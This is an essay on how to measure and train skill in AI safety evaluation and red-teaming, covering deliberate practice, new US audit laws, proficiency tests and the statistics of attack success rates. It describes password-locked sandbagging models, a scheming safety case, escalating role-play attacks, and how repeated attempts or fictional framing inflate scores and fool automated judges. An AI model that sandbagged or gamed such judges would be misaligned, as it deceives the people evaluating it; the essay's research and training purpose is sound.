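# Measures of superior performance for training AI safety evaluators and red-teamers

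## What skilled performance means and why practice needs a measure of it

Before an AI company releases a new model, and often afterwards, people try to find out whether the model is dangerous. Evaluators design, run and interpret tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do, to judge its safety. Red-teamers test a system as an adversary would, by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Some people do both. The two occupations are new, and what counts as doing them well is much less clear than in chess or music. That matters for training, because people can practise efficiently only if they can tell better work from worse.

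### Two tasks and the skills they take

A model may do badly on a test of a dangerous ability because it lacks the ability or because it is sandbagging, which means hiding the ability. Evaluators have to tell these cases apart, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in doing so. One group of researchers trained five language models, some of which scored below their real ability on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Another group, of three or four people, received the models and their test results and had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. They could err by missing a sandbagging model or by flagging one that was not sandbagging.

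A red-teamer may be told only to "make the AI behave badly", an instruction that Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) quote in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* from an exercise at the AI company Anthropic. The tester types a direct question into a chat window, then tries a role-play, then an innocent-looking request that leads up to a harmful one, until the model produces something it should not. Often that is the only aim. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes such red-teaming as an "existence proof", meaning that it yields an example of bad behaviour without anyone trying to count anything.

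Both jobs combine several skills. The tester has to choose what to test, and the choices tend to be narrow. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most AI experts overlook threats from insiders and most testing takes place only in English. The tester then has to elicit the model's capabilities, which means getting it to show what it can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which changing the elicitation method moved the results on some tasks far more than changing the model version did. A tester who elicits poorly will therefore make the model look weaker than it is. Judging the results is a separate skill. The model-builders in the sandbagging exercise gave some harmless models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, which made innocent results look suspicious.

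Sometimes the right answer is that the evidence does not settle the question. Google DeepMind made a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, claiming that its model was incapable of scheming, or covertly working against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) presents a counter-case by outside reviewers, who objected that the company had not proved the model wasn't sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), that one of the test suites was narrow, and that the tests of stealth were less independent of one another than their number suggested. Reporting can also go wrong. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that red-team reports rarely include what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search, so a reader who learns that a model gave out dangerous instructions cannot tell how much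 danger the model added.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, expect nearly the same abilities of an experienced evaluator, including recognising when the evidence does not support a conclusion. Listing these abilities separately is useful for training, because red-teamers who are told only that they are good do not learn what to practise. Ericsson (2006), in *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice*, describes how typists who want to get faster push themselves 10 to 20 per cent above their normal speed, notice which key combinations slow them down, and drill those.

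### What Ericsson requires of practice

K. Anders Ericsson distrusted reputation as evidence of expertise, because people named as experts by their peers, often after long experience, occasionally turn out to be unexceptional when tested. Experienced programmers did not always beat computer science students on programming tasks. In blind tastings, wine experts did only slightly better than regular wine drinkers. Ericsson and a colleague had therefore proposed in 1991 that researchers should study only people who show reproducibly superior performance on representative tasks. The performance must be reproducible to rule out a single lucky result. A representative task is a standard task that captures the demands of the real work and lets researchers compare people.

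Such tasks can be hard to find where the work never repeats. No two middle games in chess are alike, and musicians choose their own pieces. Chess researchers solved this problem by giving every player the same position from a real game. Red-teaming has no equivalent in general use. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, and found that the instructions vary along thirteen dimensions. Some exercises last half an hour and others two weeks; some recruit lay participants and others licensed professionals; some never explain what counts as harmful. Two exercises that test the same system for the same class of harm may have almost nothing else in common. If one red-teamer finds nine flaws in the first exercise and another finds four in the second, those counts can't be used to rank the two people.

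Once a field has a task on which people can be compared, it can ask which practice improves performance on it. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, set out four conditions for deliberate practice:

- A well-qualified teacher works with the individual trainee, sees what that trainee could improve before the next meeting, and recommends a technique of established effectiveness.
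- The teacher conveys the goal clearly enough for the trainee to hold it in mind while practising.
- The exercise gives immediate feedback on each attempt.
- The trainee tries again, with changes, and gradually approaches the goal.

The original paper, *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer, 1993), states that without enough feedback, efficient learning is impossible and even highly motivated people improve only minimally. It also explains why a job is a poor place to practise. A baseball batter sees perhaps 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, of which one or two may bear on a particular weakness. In three hours with a dedicated pitcher, the same batter gets several hundred chances to bat. Mistakes at work also have serious consequences, so people fall back on methods they already trust.

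The need for a measure is clearest in the first condition. Before a teacher can recommend a technique as effective, somebody has to establish that it is effective by comparing people who used it with people who did not on the same task. The comparison also shows who performs well enough to learn from.

Much useful practice does not meet all these criteria, and Ericsson later gave it separate names. Purposeful practice is individual practice with a goal and feedback but without a teacher who knows established methods. Naive practice is merely taking part in an activity, such as playing friendly games of tennis or doing one's usual job. Ericsson and Harwell classify group training separately, as structured practice, because nobody tailors the exercises to the individual.

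A red-teamer who simply moves from one client's model to the next is doing naive practice, even after many years. Purposeful practice might involve taking an old model with documented flaws, trying to get better at attacks that build up over several messages, and checking each attempt against the record. This is probably the best kind of practice available now, since Kalkar and colleagues report that there are no curricula or proficiency tests for AI evaluators yet. Researchers still dispute how much of the difference between performers is due to practice, but people who practise need feedback either way.

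### How chess players and violinists train

Chess players compete under fixed rules, and their tournament results determine their ratings. The ratings identify the masters, whose published games become training material. A student plays through a master's game, choosing each move before looking at the master's, and compares the two. If they differ, the student probably overlooked something and tries to find out what. Serious players spend up to four hours a day on this, according to Ericsson. There is evidence that the exercise trains the right skill, because the quality of the moves people choose in unfamiliar positions correlates closely with their tournament strength.

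A violin student at an academy has a weekly lesson of about an hour, in which the teacher sets goals. The student works on them alone, listening for the difference between the intended sound and the actual sound. At the next lesson the teacher hears the result and sets new goals. At the Berlin academy that Ericsson and his co-authors studied, the best violinists had practised alone for over 10,000 hours by the age of 20, about 2,500 hours more than one less accomplished group and about 5,000 more than another.

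Music has nothing like a chess rating, and Ericsson and Harwell concede that it is hard to find a test of memorised playing that researchers could give easily and repeatedly. But music does have a long history of auditions and competitions with juries, and centuries of accumulated knowledge about teaching. A usable measure can evidently rest on human judgement, within limits. Ericsson and Harwell excluded studies that relied on coaches' ratings of their own players, because another coach with the same knowledge might well have rated them differently. The same problem arises when the head of a red team ranks its members from memory.

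Chess may be the more hopeful precedent for evaluators and red-teamers. Chess players study masters' games alone, and this works because the masters' moves serve as an answer key. Ericsson and Harwell class it as purposeful practice because it involves no teacher, although Ericsson had earlier presented it as deliberate practice. A new field can perhaps build answer keys sooner than it can train enough teachers.

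### What a measure has to do

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same person the same score when nothing relevant has changed. If a red-teamer breaks 15 of 20 practice models one week and 4 of 20 equally hard ones the next, the count is unreliable. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating systems that people use together with AI, distinguishes between stability over time, consistency between versions of a test, and consistency among a test's parts. It adds agreement between raters when people or models do the scoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites researchers who question whether red-teaming can give reliable and reproducible results.

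Reliability can also depend on who is being measured. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, Ericsson and Harwell cite a reliability of 0.95 for chess masters' ratings but only about 0.6 for average players' ratings, possibly because average players enter fewer tournaments. A measure that ranks the best red-teamers well could still be too noisy to show a beginner whether last month's practice helped.

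Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the skill it is named after. A count of harmful outputs lacks it if the count rises whenever the organisers hand out better instructions. Feffer and colleagues launched 22,500 attacks on five target models, using the same language model as the attacker throughout and changing only its instructions. Instructions that contained examples were associated with a higher attack success rate (the share of attacks that a judge counts as having worked), and instructions that defined the harm explicitly were associated with a lower one. Because the attacker was the same in every condition, its ability can't explain these differences. We don't know whether human red-teamers react the same way, but anyone who compares their scores across exercises assumes that they don't.

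Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts an outcome that matters outside the test. A red-teaming contest has criterion validity if people who do well in it go on to find more of the serious flaws in real products. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes concurrent validity, in which the score agrees with an outside standard available now, from predictive validity, in which the score forecasts later performance.

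Ground truth is the correct answer to a test case, known independently of the person being tested. For example, if an organiser trains a model to give out a forbidden recipe only when asked in Welsh, the organiser knows what the flaw is and can say with certainty which red-teamers found it.

From these requirements and Ericsson's come four questions to put to any candidate measure:

- Do practitioners agree on it? If every organisation keeps its own score, nobody can find out who is best or which training works. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* reports that the field lacks consensus on scope, structure and assessment criteria.
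- Is it reliable? If not, a trainee cannot tell improvement from luck.
- Does it predict work that matters? Otherwise people get better at the test alone.
- Does it return feedback soon enough to learn from? A count of the accidents that a tester failed to prevent might be a perfectly valid measure, and useless for practice if it arrives three years later.

### Why a miss usually goes unseen

An evaluator who wrongly concludes that a model is hiding no abilities may not find out about the mistake. Once the company releases the model, the hidden ability may never come to light, somebody may misuse it without anyone tracing the harm back, or the harm may come long after the evaluator has moved on to other models. A red-teamer who gives up one phrasing short of the one that works doesn't find out either. By contrast, a chess player who overlooks a move sees it when the opponent plays it, or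 when comparing their choice with a master's game.

Successful attacks are easier to learn from because the harmful output is visible, even if people may disagree about how harmful it is. A clean result gives much less information about the tester. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) makes the formal point that a pass from an evaluator who is too coarse for the task looks exactly like a pass from an adequate one. A clean result is also weak evidence that the model is safe because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns, bugs frequently escape red teams, particularly those with limited access or resources.

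The problem gets worse as the flaw gets rarer. If a model gives a harmful answer in one conversation out of 100, 500 independent attempts have a less than 1 per cent chance of missing it. At one in 10,000, that chance is about 95 per cent. A better red-teamer, whose attacks work twice as often, would still find nothing about 90 per cent of the time, so a single exercise would not be enough to tell the two testers apart. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the general boundary and finds that eight evaluation suites are large enough for common harms but too small by several orders of magnitude for rare, catastrophic ones. A tester's record is therefore least informative for the flaws that matter most.

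False alarms can also go undetected, because a company that retrains or withholds a model on an evaluator's warning may never learn whether the warning was right. In the sandbagging exercise of Taylor and colleagues, the evaluators in the first phase classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and flagging all three harmless ones. They could learn this afterwards because the people who built the models knew which ones were sandbagging. A company that submits its own new model for testing usually doesn't know whether the model is sandbagging.

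## What laws, standards and certificates require of evaluators

Any agreement among evaluators about what skilled work looks like would probably be written into licence conditions, technical standards or exam marking schemes. Kalkar and colleagues, who reviewed American laws and bills on the independent testing of AI, conclude that there are no criteria or institutions for certifying AI evaluators. Demand for outside evaluators is growing anyway. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their laboratories, and Illinois has made annual outside audits compulsory for the largest developers from 2028. Somebody will have to decide who is competent to do this work and on what evidence.

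That evidence can be credentials (degrees, licences and certificates), recorded experience of similar work, documented methods (written procedures that an outsider can inspect), or measured performance (a score on cases whose answers the examiner knows). Only measured performance shows directly how well somebody does the work, and none of the laws described below appears to require it.

### What the new laws accept as proof of competence

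California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, creates an official designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs). The text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an auditor with "demonstrated expertise" in assessing the risks of AI systems. An applicant must submit its qualifications, the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and documents that allow the state's Government Operations Agency to verify the application. The agency must also consider whether the organisation employs or engages people with enough technical expertise. It therefore judges competence by credentials, staff and documented methods. No provision requires an applicant to find a planted flaw in a model or to show how often its earlier conclusions were right.

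The agency could still add such a test. It has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation, and it must first convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law does not prevent these groups from recommending that applicants prove their competence on cases with known answers. However, the agency must also align its criteria, as far as practicable, with existing professional standards for audit and assurance. Accountants did not write those standards to test whether someone can distinguish a sandbagging model from a weak one, so this requirement may make such a test less likely.

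Supervision after designation also relies on documents. Every year an IVO must report its methods and any changes to its application, governance or funding, but it need not report whether its findings later proved correct. The agency's procedures for suspending an IVO must cover misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping, cybersecurity lapses, departures from appropriate standards, and conduct that "reasonably calls into question" the organisation's competence. Such conduct could include missing a danger that later came to light.

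A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit must register first, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit is, roughly, an audit of the controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Auditors must give the agency specified information, display a registration number in their advertising and sign their reports. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove offenders. The digest describes no examination, and complaints are unlikely to identify auditors who overlook a hidden ability in an AI system.

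Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further than either Californian law by requiring large developers to hire an auditor. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier AI (the most capable models). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* adds that this competence includes experience employing or contracting experts. A firm can meet that condition by hiring people with the right background, but this leaves open how the firm should judge their ability.

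The phrase "generally accepted" is also a problem. Accountants have generally accepted standards for auditing company accounts, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found no universally accepted audit criteria for frontier AI, and none detailed enough to use. The Illinois requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that this gives the field roughly a year and a half to build the expertise.

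According to DLA Piper (2026), the Illinois auditor checks whether a developer complies with the part of the law on frontier AI frameworks, the published documents in which developers explain how they manage severe risks. An auditor could do much of this by reading records and interviewing staff, without trying to break a model, so even an excellent record as an Illinois auditor would be weak evidence of skill at red-teaming.

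Other American measures are no more specific about the skill evaluators need. Kalkar and colleagues list a Connecticut pilot for up to five expert-led IVOs and a Virginia study of whether IVOs are worth having. Ohio's HB 628, still a bill, would license organisations with sufficiently rigorous methods and withdraw the licence if those methods became obsolete. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed by the Department of Commerce.

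The two Californian laws are much more detailed about independence than about skill. SB 813 bars an IVO from accepting payment that depends on its findings, and AB 1405 forbids auditors to negotiate for a job with the company they are auditing. Regulators can enforce rules like these by checking contracts and payrolls. The rules are also necessary, because an evaluator's skill is no use if they distort the results. But an honest evaluator who is bad at the job can report a dangerous model as safe, and the laws give regulators few ways to notice.

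### Testing evaluators on cases with known answers

Kalkar and colleagues propose to fill this gap with proficiency tests, in which practitioners work on cases whose answers the test provider knows. Forensic laboratories already use such tests. The tests would cover the whole job, from designing an evaluation to recognising weak evidence. An accredited certification body would arrange them and issue a credential, which Kalkar and colleagues suggest calling "Certified Evaluation Professional". An organisation could keep its IVO status only if its staff held current certificates.

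The paper would hold test providers to ISO/IEC 17043:2023, an international standard that sets requirements for the competence, impartiality and consistency of organisations that run proficiency tests. This is useful, because a badly run test is worse than none, but the standard applies only to the provider. Somebody would still have to build the models with known flaws, decide which flaws are representative of real work, and set the score that counts as good.

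Where feasible, the provider would hide some test cases in routine work, so that evaluators did not know which cases were tests. People who know they are being tested may take more care than usual, and a hidden case shows whether they perform as well in their everyday work. In AI evaluation, one of the models an organisation receives in a year might be a test case in which the provider has concealed an ability. The evaluators would write their usual report, and the provider would compare it with the known answer.

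Hidden tests would be harder to arrange for AI evaluators than for a laboratory that handles hundreds of similar samples. Evaluators generally know which company's model they are testing, so the company would have to take part in the deception and supply a model that behaves like its others. The work is also slow. In the sandbagging exercise of Taylor and colleagues, a team had 160 person-hours for five models. At that rate, an evaluator might complete only a handful of test cases in a year, which is too few to judge the evaluator reliably.

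Suppose a good evaluator classifies 80 per cent of test cases correctly and a mediocre one 60 per cent. If candidates must get four out of five cases right to pass, the good evaluator would fail about one time in four, and the mediocre one would pass about one time in three. With 20 cases and a pass mark of 14, the good evaluator would fail only about 9 per cent of the time, but the mediocre one would still pass about a quarter of the time. A proficiency scheme for evaluators would therefore need either many short cases, which may not resemble the real work, or several years of results before anyone relied on them.

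Kalkar and colleagues point out that evaluators can apply a method correctly even when it cannot support their conclusions. For example, evaluators might flawlessly administer a standard questionnaire to a model that conceals its abilities from questionnaires. The paper therefore assigns the validation of methods to separate research bodies and makes it a distinct condition of an IVO's status. In training, the answer to a test case has to come from how the model was built. If it comes from the approved method's results, candidates will learn to reproduce the method's mistakes.

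Besides the tests, the paper proposes that an oversight body review completed evaluations. It would review a random sample, along with the evaluations that had the most serious consequences or attracted credible complaints, and mark each as accepted, accepted with corrections, or materially deficient. The marks would influence which organisations receive further work. Drawing conclusions that the evidence supports is part of an evaluator's skill, and a reviewer can check this from the file, but the file will not usually reveal a flaw that the evaluator missed.

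Kalkar and colleagues also recommend that IVOs not be paid more for finding more failures. This is sensible because paying per failure would encourage evaluators to report trivial ones. It is also a reason not to rank evaluators by the raw number of failures they find.

### Accrediting auditors and repeating their audits

Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme to produce many more auditors quickly without lowering quality. The foundation tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then earn endorsements in specialities such as capability evaluation, alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended), cybersecurity and biosecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation based on their certified staff and quality management. People without accreditation could still work in limited roles, such as technical analysis, and learn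 on the job. Brundage and colleagues consider academic researchers a promising source of recruits because many already have the technical skills.

The specialities are better than a single licence, because skill in one kind of testing may not carry over to another. Kalkar and colleagues similarly argue that an organisation fit to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms should not automatically be allowed to assess a model's ability to mount cyberattacks. The tiers in *Frontier AI Auditing* describe people's knowledge and skills, but the proposal does not specify a task on which candidates for an endorsement would compete, or what result would earn one.

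Its proposals for checking audits come closer to measuring performance. One is to examine how far auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence (inter-rater reliability). Another is to have a separate auditor with equivalent access repeat the audit (re-performance). A body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies, could commission these repeat audits and revoke the accreditation of auditors who did badly.

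Auditors can agree and still be wrong, so agreement between them is an imperfect measure of skill. Kalkar and colleagues describe the present pool of evaluators as small and closely entangled with the staff of the AI companies, and cite a warning that it may become an intellectual "monoculture". Two evaluators who trained in the same office are likely to overlook the same things, so high agreement between them would be less reassuring than high agreement between evaluators with no such connection.

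Re-performance gives better information because a repeat audit can find what the original missed. It also allows a rough estimate of how much each auditor misses. Suppose one auditor finds 12 serious flaws in a system, another, working separately, finds 10, and 8 flaws appear on both lists. The first auditor found 8 of the second's 10, which suggests a detection rate of about 80 per cent. The second found 8 of the first's 12, which suggests a rate of about 67 per cent. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the size of animal populations, by catching and marking animals, then catching a second sample.

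The calculation assumes that the auditors search independently and that all the flaws are about equally easy to find. If both auditors tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, their findings will overlap more than the calculation assumes, and both will appear better than they are. The estimate may still be useful for comparing two auditors of the same system, and it needs no planted faults. But an organisation must pay for the same audit twice, which is probably why Brundage and colleagues present re-performance as an inspection method for an oversight body rather than as routine practice.

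The same paper mentions AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations of AI. Under AEF-1, evaluators disclose who they are, what they examined, what access they had, what restrictions they accepted on publishing, and any conflicts of interest. Readers need this information, but it does not measure how well the evaluators did the work, and evaluators who did it badly could still comply in full.

### The claim that evaluator ability is log-normal

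How much a minimum standard achieves depends partly on how much the people who meet it differ in ability. Esposito and Zhang (2026) claim in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that the capability of evaluators within any professional domain is approximately log-normal, with a small group at the top that they call the "evaluative 1%". They are writing about the people who write the hardest questions for benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models, so their claim covers only one part of an evaluator's work and does not extend to red-teamers.

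A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. Most people then have moderate amounts of it and a few have very large amounts. If ability is log-normal and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the best 1 per cent of people hold about 9 per cent of all the ability in the field. If ability instead follows an ordinary bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 per cent of the average, they hold about 1.4 per cent. In the first case, the field should spend heavily on finding its few exceptional evaluators and working out what they do. In the second, raising the general standard would achieve more.

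Esposito and Zhang neither offer nor cite any measurement of ability to support the claim. Elsewhere they cite textbooks on test theory for a similar statement, but it concerns the difficulty of test questions. Their own data concern pay and come from the records of micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI, on more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average these people earned 15 to 25 per cent more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was 35 to 50 per cent for those in the upper quartile of task difficulty and scarcity of credentials, and close to zero for routine tasks. After allowing for domain, credentials and experience, the hardest quarter of tasks paid about 28 percentage points more than the easiest.

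These figures show that clients pay extra for difficult work, and they suggest that people who can do it are scarce. They don't show how ability is distributed, because pay also depends on how urgently clients need somebody and how few candidates hold the right licence. If clients all want the best person available, a small difference in ability can produce a large difference in pay, so pay can be skewed even if ability is distributed symmetrically. The micro1 records include quality scores for the work, which would be better evidence of ability, but the paper does not report how those scores are distributed.

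The claim has a respectable theoretical argument behind it. According to Esposito and Zhang, a top evaluator needs domain expertise, judgement that nobody can reduce to rules, familiarity with how AI systems fail, and skill at designing tests. If these abilities multiply, so that a serious weakness in one spoils the rest, people who have all of them will be rare and performance will tend towards a log-normal distribution. If strength in one can make up for weakness in another, the abilities behave more like a sum, and performance will look more like a bell curve. Nobody can tell by reflection alone whether the abilities multiply or add.

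Ability also has no natural unit. The same group of evaluators might look very unequal if we count the flaws they find, and much less so if we record the hardest type of flaw each of them finds half the time. A claim about the shape of the distribution therefore has no definite meaning until people agree on a scale. To test the log-normal claim, researchers would have to give a large and varied group of evaluators the same cases, with known answers and a wide range of difficulty. Esposito and Zhang list as an open question how evaluators' credentials relate to the difficulty of the questions they can write. Until somebody does this work, the log-normal claim is a conjecture, and a training programme should not be designed around it.

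### Credentials as a stopgap

Kalkar and colleagues argue that regulators should designate IVOs without waiting for proficiency tests, based on what can be verified today: technical expertise, domain knowledge and documented quality management. Requirements would be proportionate to an organization's size, so a small consultancy might need only detailed protocols and declarations of interest. Regulators would also require measured performance and validated methods as these became available.

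I think this is right as far as it goes — but the point deserves its reasons.

Illinois will need auditors in 2028 even if no one has built a test for them by then, and checking qualifications at least keeps out applicants who have never worked with a language model. Brundage and colleagues add that accreditation gives people a reason to improve their skills, and that the accrediting body can raise its requirements over time. A registry of certified evaluators would also give researchers a group to test.

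The stopgap risks becoming permanent, because organisations that have paid for certificates have little reason to welcome a test that some of their staff might fail. Experience is a doubtful substitute for such a test, since Ericsson found that experienced programmers did not always outperform students. Esposito and Zhang expect that even highly credentialed professionals will be ineffective at writing hard test questions for AI systems if they do not know how those systems fail.

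Even a well-designed certificate sets a floor and does not rank the people above it. Part of the reason is that a pass conceals the score: a candidate who scraped through and one who got everything right hold the same certificate. Publishing the scores would help less than one might expect, because of how tests work. Esposito and Zhang express the power of a question to tell AI systems apart as

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

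where θ is the difficulty of the question, c is the capability of the best systems, and z, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the question has leaked or developers have prepared for it. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches capability and falls away on either side. They draw on item response theory, which psychologists developed for testing people, and the same logic applies to an exam for evaluators. An examiner who wants to exclude the incompetent will choose questions close to the pass mark. Strong candidates will answer nearly all of them correctly, so their scores will bunch together at the top even if their abilities differ greatly. To rank them, the examiner would need much harder cases, and would have to replace those cases as they leaked.

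A prospective buyer of any AI red-teaming certificate can ask whether the exam requires candidates to attack a working system or to answer questions about attacks, how the provider chose the pass mark, and whether the provider has evidence of the exam's reliability and criterion validity. Without such evidence, the certificate shows only that its holder completed a course or passed an exam of unknown quality.

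Kalkar and colleagues model recertification on the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which requires holders of its privacy certificate to renew it every two years. That may be often enough to keep evaluators' knowledge current, but red-teamers in training need results from their practice much sooner, on tasks hard enough to leave room for improvement.

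## Studies of attack success rate as a measurement

Red-teamers in training can already get one score within minutes, the attack success rate. A person, a classifier or a language model judges whether each attack worked. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found the rate in 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed. Researchers mostly use it to compare AI systems or attack methods. Trainees could also use it to track their progress from month to month, but only if it reflects their skill rather than the circumstances of the test.

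### The formula and what goes into it

A study usually starts from a list of goals, each a harmful request that the target model ought to refuse. The tester makes one or more attempts at each goal, and the judge assesses the responses. In slightly simplified form, the common definition in Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, is

ASR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

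where n is the number of goals, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge accepts at least one of up to K responses to goal i, and 0 if it accepts none. A tester who achieves 12 goals out of 50 has a rate of 24 per cent. Despite its name, this is a share of goals and not of attacks.

The rate depends on the target model and its settings, such as how much randomness it uses in choosing words. It also depends on the requests the attacker tries, and some lists of supposedly harmful requests include ones that are not very harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a 2025 NeurIPS position paper by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, examines 160 requests from an earlier evaluation, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly violated the policy it was meant to violate. Models complied with between 31 and 52 per cent of the 160 requests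 without any attack. Comparing rates between kinds of harm is also risky, because the list of requests for one kind may be much harder than the list for another.

Attack success rate depends on the number of attempts and how researchers combine their results. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes the average over all attempts from the share of goals for which any attempt succeeds. Suppose a red-teamer makes five attempts at each of ten goals, and ten of the fifty attempts work. The average is 20 per cent. The any-of-five rate is 100 per cent if each goal accounts for one success, but 20 per cent if two easy goals account for all ten. Other papers report the rate of the single prompt that works best across all goals. Researchers have used the label "Top-1" for both this rate and the any-attempt rate, so readers can't always tell which one a paper reports.

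### Why repeated attempts raise the rate

If an attack works with probability p on each independent try, it works at least once in K tries with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

If an attack succeeds with probability p = 0.01 on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in K = 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98 per cent. When one success is enough to count, this attack can therefore score almost as well as one that always succeeds.

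The number 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised. The paper reported a rate of 89 per cent for its own method and 31 per cent for a rival. It tested its own method by generating eight responses under each of 49 settings and picking the most promising of the 392. It tested the rival by refining each prompt over 500 steps but generating only one response. One method may well have been better, but these two figures can't show that.

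Chouldechova and colleagues also ran the unmodified requests on two versions of the model Llama 2. The success rate for a single response stayed at around 20 per cent under most settings, but the rate at which at least one of 49 responses succeeded rose as the settings made the output more random. The added randomness moved many goals from practically no chance of success to a small one, and a small chance is enough when there are many tries. Suppose two models each comply on 1 per cent of tries on average. If every goal has a 1 per cent chance with the first model, 392 tries will achieve about 98 per cent of the goals. If one goal in a hundred always works with the second model and the rest never do, 392 tries will achieve 1 per cent.

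Repeating an unchanged request can succeed about as often as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 requests to a Llama 2 model fifty times, with randomness set high, and the judge counted at least one response as a success for 83 per cent of them. The best specialised attack in the earlier evaluation had scored 88 per cent on that model, with a somewhat different judge, and most of the others had scored below 60. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 unchanged requests 100 times. One of their judges counted at least one success for all 50 requests and another for half of them, though both had counted none when each request was tried only once.

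The formula assumes that tries are independent and equally likely to work. A skilled person changes approach after a failure, so the chance of success should improve from one try to the next, and the speed of that improvement may be a large part of the skill. The any-attempt rate does not measure that speed, because a tester gets full credit for a goal whether they succeed on the second try or the three-hundredth. The average number of attempts would show the difference, but only 6 of the 76 papers in Wan and colleagues' review reported it.

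### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues start with a medical trial in which 65 per cent of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40 per cent on the old one. These figures are undisputed as a description of the patients in the trial, but calling the new treatment superior makes a claim about future patients and assumes that three-year survival is the right standard. Similarly, an observed attack success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability, and researchers want to compare the underlying probabilities.

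To define that probability, researchers have to state what counts as success, what population of goals they mean, and what conditions the attacker works under. Two rates can then be meaningfully compared if they pass two tests. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that comparing the underlying probabilities would bear on the claim. Comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another fails this test however large the sample is, and so does comparing one response with the best of 392 responses.

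The second is measurement validity, which here means that each observed rate accurately measures its own underlying probability. Errors by the judge are the main threat. If α is the true probability of success, the rate that researchers should expect to observe is

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both give way half the time, with a judge that is 80 per cent accurate on each. For one system the judge recognises 90 per cent of successes and wrongly accepts 30 per cent of failures, which gives a rate of 60 per cent. For the other the figures are 76 and 16 per cent, and the rate is 46 per cent. The second system looks safer, although the only difference between them is in the mistakes the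 judge makes.

It is hard to know whether a rate passes the second test, because nobody observes true success directly. Researchers instead check automated judges against human labels, which helps only if people agree about what is harmful.

### Two people instead of two systems

Chouldechova and colleagues write about systems and attack methods, so applying their argument to red-teamers extends it. For a red-teamer, the underlying probability is the chance of achieving a goal drawn from a stated population of goals, against a stated model, within stated limits on time and attempts, and by a stated standard of success. Red-teamers' success rates are not comparable if any of these conditions differ.

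Attempt budgets make comparing testers especially difficult. If the score is an any-attempt rate, a tester whose script resends a request 392 times will beat a more thoughtful colleague who sends ten carefully chosen messages. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adds that entrants in open competitions range from highly skilled attackers to people who spam the submission form, so an average over all of them can mislead.

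Judges can also favour one person's style. Suppose two testers each truly achieve 20 per cent of their goals, and the judge recognises 90 per cent of real successes for both. One tester works in plain English, and the judge wrongly accepts 5 per cent of that tester's failures. The other uses elaborate fictional scenarios, and the judge wrongly accepts 30 per cent. By the formula above, the first scores 22 per cent and the second 42 per cent. A trainee who studied the second tester's methods would learn to fool the judge.

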